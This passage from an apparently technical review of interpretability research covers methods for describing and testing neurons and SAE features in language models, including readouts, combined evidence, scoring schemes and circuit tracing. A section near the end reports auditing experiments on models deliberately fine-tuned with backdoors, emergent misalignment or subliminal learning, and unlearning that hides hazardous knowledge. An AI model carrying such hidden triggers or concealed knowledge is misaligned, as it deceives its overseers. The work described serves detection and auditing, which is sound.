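### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, revisited the objection that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. They used the J-lens, a tool in the same family as the logit lens, to interpret a neuron's output vector, which is what the neuron adds to the model's internal state. They found that the activation evidence and causal evidence differed, but not because of an error.

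Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Without this consistency, any readout of these outputs would be hard to trust.

Their main example is a neuron that promotes "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, although its output effect is the same in both cases. The inputs do have something in common, since the next word in each case is likely to be "John", but an explainer looking for a shared topic could easily miss this.

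Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If that holds more widely, much of what researchers have called polysemanticity is about when neurons fire rather than what they add. This is a share of cases, so it doesn't show how many neurons ever add two unrelated concepts at once. The remaining cases don't necessarily involve one clear concept either, since a neuron can add something that no list of tokens describes well. An output vector with a single meaning can also have different effects in different contexts, as Hoang and colleagues found for SAE features.

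A readout can also be right even if switching off the neuron changes nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If several neurons promote "John", the model may still give the right answer without one of them.

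## Methods that combine activations, outputs and interventions

A description of the trade-war feature based only on the texts that activate it would leave out war, and one based only on the tokens it promotes would leave out business competition. Some methods therefore combine the two kinds of evidence, and a few add experiments on the component itself. These methods also need testing, and an easy test can make their descriptions look better than they are.

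### Three sources for one description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the same components from three sources, always with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. One source was the usual top-activating examples. Another was the vocabulary projection, from which the explainer saw the 50 highest and the 50 lowest tokens. The last was steering. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, once normally and once with the component's activation fixed at a high value $m$. They then averaged the change in each token's score over all positions $p$:

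$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\text{score}_t\big(p,\ \text{do}(a_i = m)\big) - \text{score}_t(p)\Big]$$

The explainer received the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. Unlike the projection, steering includes the later layers' effects.

The researchers merged the sources either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once, including the five strongest passages, or by writing a description from each source and joining the descriptions end to end. They also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse in every case.

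The sample consisted of 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five neutral ones. A description passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model on three neutral openings at four strengths, which gave 12 short texts. A judge saw these alongside 12 texts from each of two random components and had to pick the set that fitted the description.

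Descriptions written from top-activating examples did better on the input test, while those written from the projection or from steering usually did better on the output test, often by 15–30%. Descriptions that combined all three sources usually beat those from any single source on both tests. For Gemma-2, the gain over the best single source was 6–10%.

The exception was the Llama neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, who had kept the candidates with the best simulation scores. These descriptions scored highest on the input test, slightly ahead of those based on the merged evidence, but scored lower than the output-based descriptions on the output test.

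### How much the two tests ask

A judge that ignored the description would pass the output test a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right texts in a share $p$ of cases and guesses in the rest, the score $s$ is

$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

The better descriptions scored about 66% for residual-stream SAE features and 45–50% for MLP components. Under this simple model, the judge recognised about half of the residual-stream features and only 18–25% of the MLP components. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP components are harder to steer with because each MLP layer changes the state only gradually.

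The input test is more lenient than it looks. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so one activating sentence out of five is normally enough to pass. For example, the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". But if 30% of the sentences that a model writes from this description contained "don't stop" or "won't stop", the chance of at least one in five would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, so the description would usually pass.

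This test is even easier to pass for neurons. They are active to some degree on nearly all text, so even with an irrelevant description, the two averages would be in the right order about half the time. An irrelevant description of an SAE feature would normally fail because both averages would be zero. Scores on this test therefore can't show whether neurons or SAE features have better descriptions.

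Merged descriptions also have an advantage because neither test checks whether they correctly identify which part is the trigger and which is the effect. If the description of the trade-war feature were reversed to say that it fires on texts about war and promotes business competition, the sentence writer would still produce some sentences about business, and the judge would still recognise the texts about war. A stricter test would give the sentence writer only the part labelled as the trigger and the judge only the part labelled as the effect.

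Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions from activating texts with descriptions from the projection by hand for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade-war feature. For another 23, the projection gave a more general version of the concept, and for 13 there was no clear relation. One of the descriptions in the last group was "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts". It passed the tests even though it is broad enough to fit most newspaper articles, so passing does not show that a description is specific.

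Combining the sources fixes the most obvious fault of descriptions written from activating texts, which is that they omit the component's effect on the model's output. The description of what activates the component can still be too broad. The output-side sources also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may reveal little about a feature that tracks a token's position in a sentence. The researchers also didn't record whether a component promoted or suppressed the concept in its description.

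### Waking "dead" features

Evidence about a feature's effect on outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some of the Gemma-2 SAEs had never fired on the text used to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these features and identified the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from the resulting descriptions and built another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random.

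Sixty-two percent of the residual-stream features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt containing only the start-of-text token and one other token was enough. The written sentences worked in 12% of these cases.

The result shows that features often seem "dead" only because the dataset lacked the right text. It is weaker evidence that the output-based descriptions are right, because 1,600 prompts give a feature many chances to fire, and any activation above zero counted. Comparing this rate with the rate for randomly chosen tokens would show how much the readouts helped.

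Gemma-2 may also suit this method unusually well. It uses the same vectors for input tokens and for scoring output tokens, and Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features are closely aligned. A feature that promotes a token therefore tends to activate on that token too, particularly when there is little other text to change the model's internal state. Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output vectors, so promoted tokens may be a poorer guide to what activates its features.

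### Four scores for one description

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. The first three concern activations, and faithfulness concerns steering. Unlike a single pass or fail, these scores can help a researcher see what to fix.

For clarity, a language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare the component's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. Using the AUC, the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, the score is

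$$\text{clarity} = |2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$$

The absolute value gives credit to neurons that represent a concept by negative activations.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only. The researchers sample passages from the top of the component's range and from lower down, and a language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. They drop the passages in the middle category. Purity uses the same ratings but measures average precision. If one goes down the list of passages from the strongest activation to the weakest, with $p_j$ for the precision and $r_j$ for the recall at step $j$, then

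$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

These two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a component fires on 100 of 1,000 passages. Of those 100, 20 contain the described concept and 80 are about something else, with both kinds spread evenly across the range of activation strengths. None of the 900 silent passages contains the concept. On average, a concept passage then outranks all 900 silent passages and half of the other 80, so the AUC is 940/980 and responsiveness is 0.92. Purity is only about 0.2. High responsiveness with low purity is therefore typical of a description that covers only one of a component's several meanings.

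Clarity detects a different mistake, which is describing a feature too broadly. One SAE feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the passages that activate the feature contain the word and few other passages do. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing rather than use the expression. The "stop" feature would probably show the same pattern.

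Like the test used in *CoSy*, clarity can't detect when a description is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'". Combining it with purity should catch this error, because the rater would mark "won't stop" as lacking the concept despite its strong activation.

### What the four scores found

For the faithfulness score, the model continues random passages while the researchers scale the component's activation by several factors, and a language model judges how many continuations contain the concept. With $R_0$ for the share when the activation is zero and $R_{\max}$ for the highest share at any factor,

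$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 2% of texts with the component off and at most 20% with it amplified, the score is 0.18.

Puri and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 random components at a time. The table compares descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B from different sources. TF-IDF is a statistic used to find distinctive words.

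| Score | Top-activating examples, with new prompts | Top-activating examples, from Neuronpedia | TF-IDF | Vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The projection did best on steering and worst on clarity, which agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The new prompts had an advantage, though, because the researchers had refined them using *FADE*'s results. In another comparison in the same paper, the first two sets of descriptions scored 0.17 for faithfulness instead of 0.21, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

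Among the Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues had described, the 10% with the best simulation scores had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, but lower purity. Choosing descriptions by simulation score would therefore not remove the neurons with several meanings.

Larger SAEs were harder to describe. When the SAE had four times as many features, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues think that the larger SAE splits concepts more finely and that the explainer misses the finer distinctions. They also got better descriptions by giving the explainer numerical activations than by marking tokens, though the gain was at most 0.03 on any score. Choi and colleagues had found the opposite.

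Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.01 on faithfulness and SAE features about 0.17, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers changed the two kinds of activation differently. They set an SAE feature to multiples of the highest activation it had ever reached, whereas they multiplied a neuron's current activation by each factor. If a neuron is barely active on a random passage, multiplying its activation by ten still leaves it barely active.

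The faithfulness score has other problems, some of which Puri and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't check whether the steered text is coherent, and it misses components that suppress a concept. It also takes the best result over all factors, so chance alone can give a small positive score. The formula has no control for random directions, unlike the tests in *SAEScientist-Bench*.

Errors by the rater affect the other scores. When GPT-4o found no trace of the concept in a passage, the usual rater, GPT-4o mini, disagreed 6.6% of the time. That was about 16,000 passages in the sample, nearly as many as the 19,716 in which GPT-4o found the concept clearly present. GPT-4o mini put some of these passages in the middle category, which is not counted, but the rest could make a good description look impure.

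*FADE* makes it easier to see why a description fails, but it doesn't generate a better one. It also can't show whether the description is poor or no short description would fit the component.

### Reading a feature from its weights

All these methods use a language model as explainer, judge or both. Liu and Deng use no explainer or judge for most of their analysis, and they need no dataset. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the input embeddings of the model being studied to see which tokens should activate the feature, and project its decoder vector onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes.

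They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group by three measures. The top ten tokens must be spelled alike, meaning that few single-letter changes turn one into another. The model must also represent them as similar, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three, with higher shares in the first and last layers than in the middle.

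The researchers set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so the percentages depend partly on that choice. The pattern across layers persisted when they moved the cut-offs. The classification also agreed closely with labels from a language model that was not shown the results (average kappa of 0.83). Spelling is a narrow criterion, so a feature that promoted "war", "battle" and "siege" might well fail even though it would be clear to a reader.

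Liu and Deng then used ablation to check the output side. For 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text on which each feature fires most strongly, set the feature to zero, and measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a matching norm. The semantic feature caused the larger change in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for non-semantic ones.

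So the projection predicts an effect in the running model, at least on each feature's most favourable text. The test used only the size of the change, so it would also count a feature that lowered the score of a token it supposedly promotes. As the researchers note, the ablation doesn't test the input side.

The weights also reveal something that tokens can't. The next layer's attention heads read a feature's decoder vector, and Liu and Deng calculate how it changes what a token searches for and what makes it a match for other tokens:

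$$q_i = \text{LayerNorm}(d_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_i = \text{LayerNorm}(d_i)\,W_K$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. A feature can steer attention this way without promoting any recognisable word. Features were most involved in attention in the middle layers, where fewer of Gemma's features have a clear group of tokens. Some features that look meaningless in a vocabulary projection may therefore have a function that the projection can't show.

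Explanations based on weights don't depend on a particular collection of texts, but they lose context. For the "stop" feature, the encoder would probably match the token "stop". The condition about "don't", however, depends on information that attention has moved from an earlier token, and that information may not resemble the embedding of "don't".

### Tracing the neurons behind an answer

Weights show what a component could do, but not which components produce a given answer. Arora and colleagues traced this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentences such as "The parents…" and "The parent…", where the next word should be "are" or "is". They scored each neuron by the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that activation:

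$$\text{Attr}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

$m$ is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $m$, the neuron gets $(3 - 1) \times 0.2 = 0.4$. To calculate the sensitivity, the researchers replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on that sentence. This needs one backward pass through the model, while the older method they tested needs ten.

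To check a set of neurons $C$, they set all the others to their averages in the unaltered model and measured how much of $m$ survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when every neuron is at its average. The researchers also ablated $C$ and kept the rest. An ideal set would score 1 on the first check and 0 on the second, meaning that it is enough to produce the behaviour and that the other neurons cannot produce it alone. A set of about 200 neurons came close to both scores on held-out sentence pairs.

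They argue persuasively that earlier work needed so many more neurons because it treated the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector as neurons. Each of these numbers is a sum of thousands of neurons' contributions, and a circuit built from them had to be about 100 times as large.

Circuit tracing picks neurons for their effect on the answer, but it doesn't show what any of them means. The choice of pairs also limits what it can find. A neuron that fires equally for "parents" and "parent" gets a score of zero, even if the model couldn't produce a verb without it. Another version of the method addresses this by comparing each activation with zero, so it needs no pairs.

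Arora and colleagues studied a task that requires two steps, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. This is stronger evidence than a high agreement score, because the meaning they gave the neurons predicted what steering would do.

### Neurons grouped by the circuits they join

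Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B loses little when its weakest neuron activations are removed. They also use circuits to determine how many functions a neuron has. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then cluster these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few.

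This differs from *NeuronScope*, which separates a neuron's meanings by the texts that activate it and grades the result by how well it predicts activations. A method based only on texts would find two meanings in the "John" neuron, while a method based on circuits could find only one, depending on how much weight the clustering gives to the neurons before and after it. The number of modes, like the number of concepts, is therefore partly the researchers' choice.

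Research agents then run experiments on each neuron and write a description in plain language. Tigges and colleagues report three results for these descriptions, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

The easiest test is detection. A judge reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage, and is right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages are random text. As with the "stop" feature, random text seldom contains the near misses that would expose a description as too broad. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's positive predictions can be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. If it fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is equally accurate on activating and non-activating passages, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks would activate the neuron.

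Simulation is a harder test here than usual because the researchers put the predicted activations back into the model. They ablate the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and measure how much of the damage the simulated activations undo. They report this as a share of the most that could be undone:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

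where $L$ is the model's loss. The result was 73%. If ablation raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best possible repair brought it back to 2.02, the simulated activations would bring it to about 2.04.

Unlike correlation, recovery weights errors by the damage they do to the model's output, so the description has to be right about the tokens on which the neuron matters. But the test covers only passages with strong activations, so it provides little evidence about false matches elsewhere. Its difficulty also depends on how much of the damage a rule that doesn't use the explanation could undo. If inserting the neuron's average strong activation at every token undid half of the damage, 73% would be much less impressive than if it undid none.

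In the last test, a model writes texts from the description, and these made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, nearly 5,000 times the size of the one Neuronpedia uses for Qwen3-4B. A vague or mistaken description would be very unlikely to produce such texts, so passing the test is strong evidence that the description contains a real trigger. The test doesn't check whether the description is complete. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and texts written from a description that mentioned only Colorado could still make it fire more strongly than anything in the collection. The test also wouldn't expose a description that is too broad, because the model may choose only the most typical examples.

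A better set of tests would add passages that nearly fit the description, which for the Colorado neuron could include passages about Utah and about tornadoes in Kansas. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, and that their descriptions are most precise for strong activations, which the model also depends on most. The results come from one open model, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether they hold for models with secret architectures, but expects at least some to carry over.

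Grouping activations by circuit avoids assuming that a neuron has several functions just because the texts that activate it cover several topics. Agents that can run experiments are not limited to a fixed set of examples. Descriptions are still most likely to be wrong about rare modes and weak activations.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Another way to test an explanation is to use it in a practical task. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on evidence about both what activates them and how they affect the model's output. Unlike most tools for detecting text or steering a model, this selection needs no labelled examples or extra training.

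The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron responds to words in context, which a keyword list can't do, but a trained classifier can combine many signals and fit the exact definition of harm in its labels. Neurons look most useful when someone needs a detector before any labels exist.

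Shone and Dunlap steered the model by adding the neurons' output vectors to its state, and these worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. This is good evidence for the parts of the explanations that describe the neurons' outputs, while the detection results support the parts that describe what triggers the neurons. A neuron that works well for detection does not necessarily work well for steering, or vice versa.

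The auditing experiments compare every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had deliberately been given a hidden behaviour. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the behaviour, partly because fine-tuning reused their existing functions. An explanation written for the original model can therefore remain useful after further training.

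Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge, by a mechanism resembling a backdoor, instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers could miss this, because a model that has forgotten a fact can give the same wrong answer as one that is blocked from stating it.

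Because the selection combined several kinds of evidence, these successes don't show how much each kind contributed. A 2026 experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread was designed to separate their contributions. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features that look alike in the usual summaries. In each group, only one feature changes the model's answer when its activation is multiplied by a negative number. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one, and the researchers varied what it could see about them.

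One group concerns the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features promote tokens that suggest they are all about blue. For one of them, neither the activating texts nor the later components that use its output are specific to blue, so a vocabulary projection alone would have given it the wrong label. Telling these features apart is harder than picking the right feature from a random set, because all the candidates fit the obvious description.
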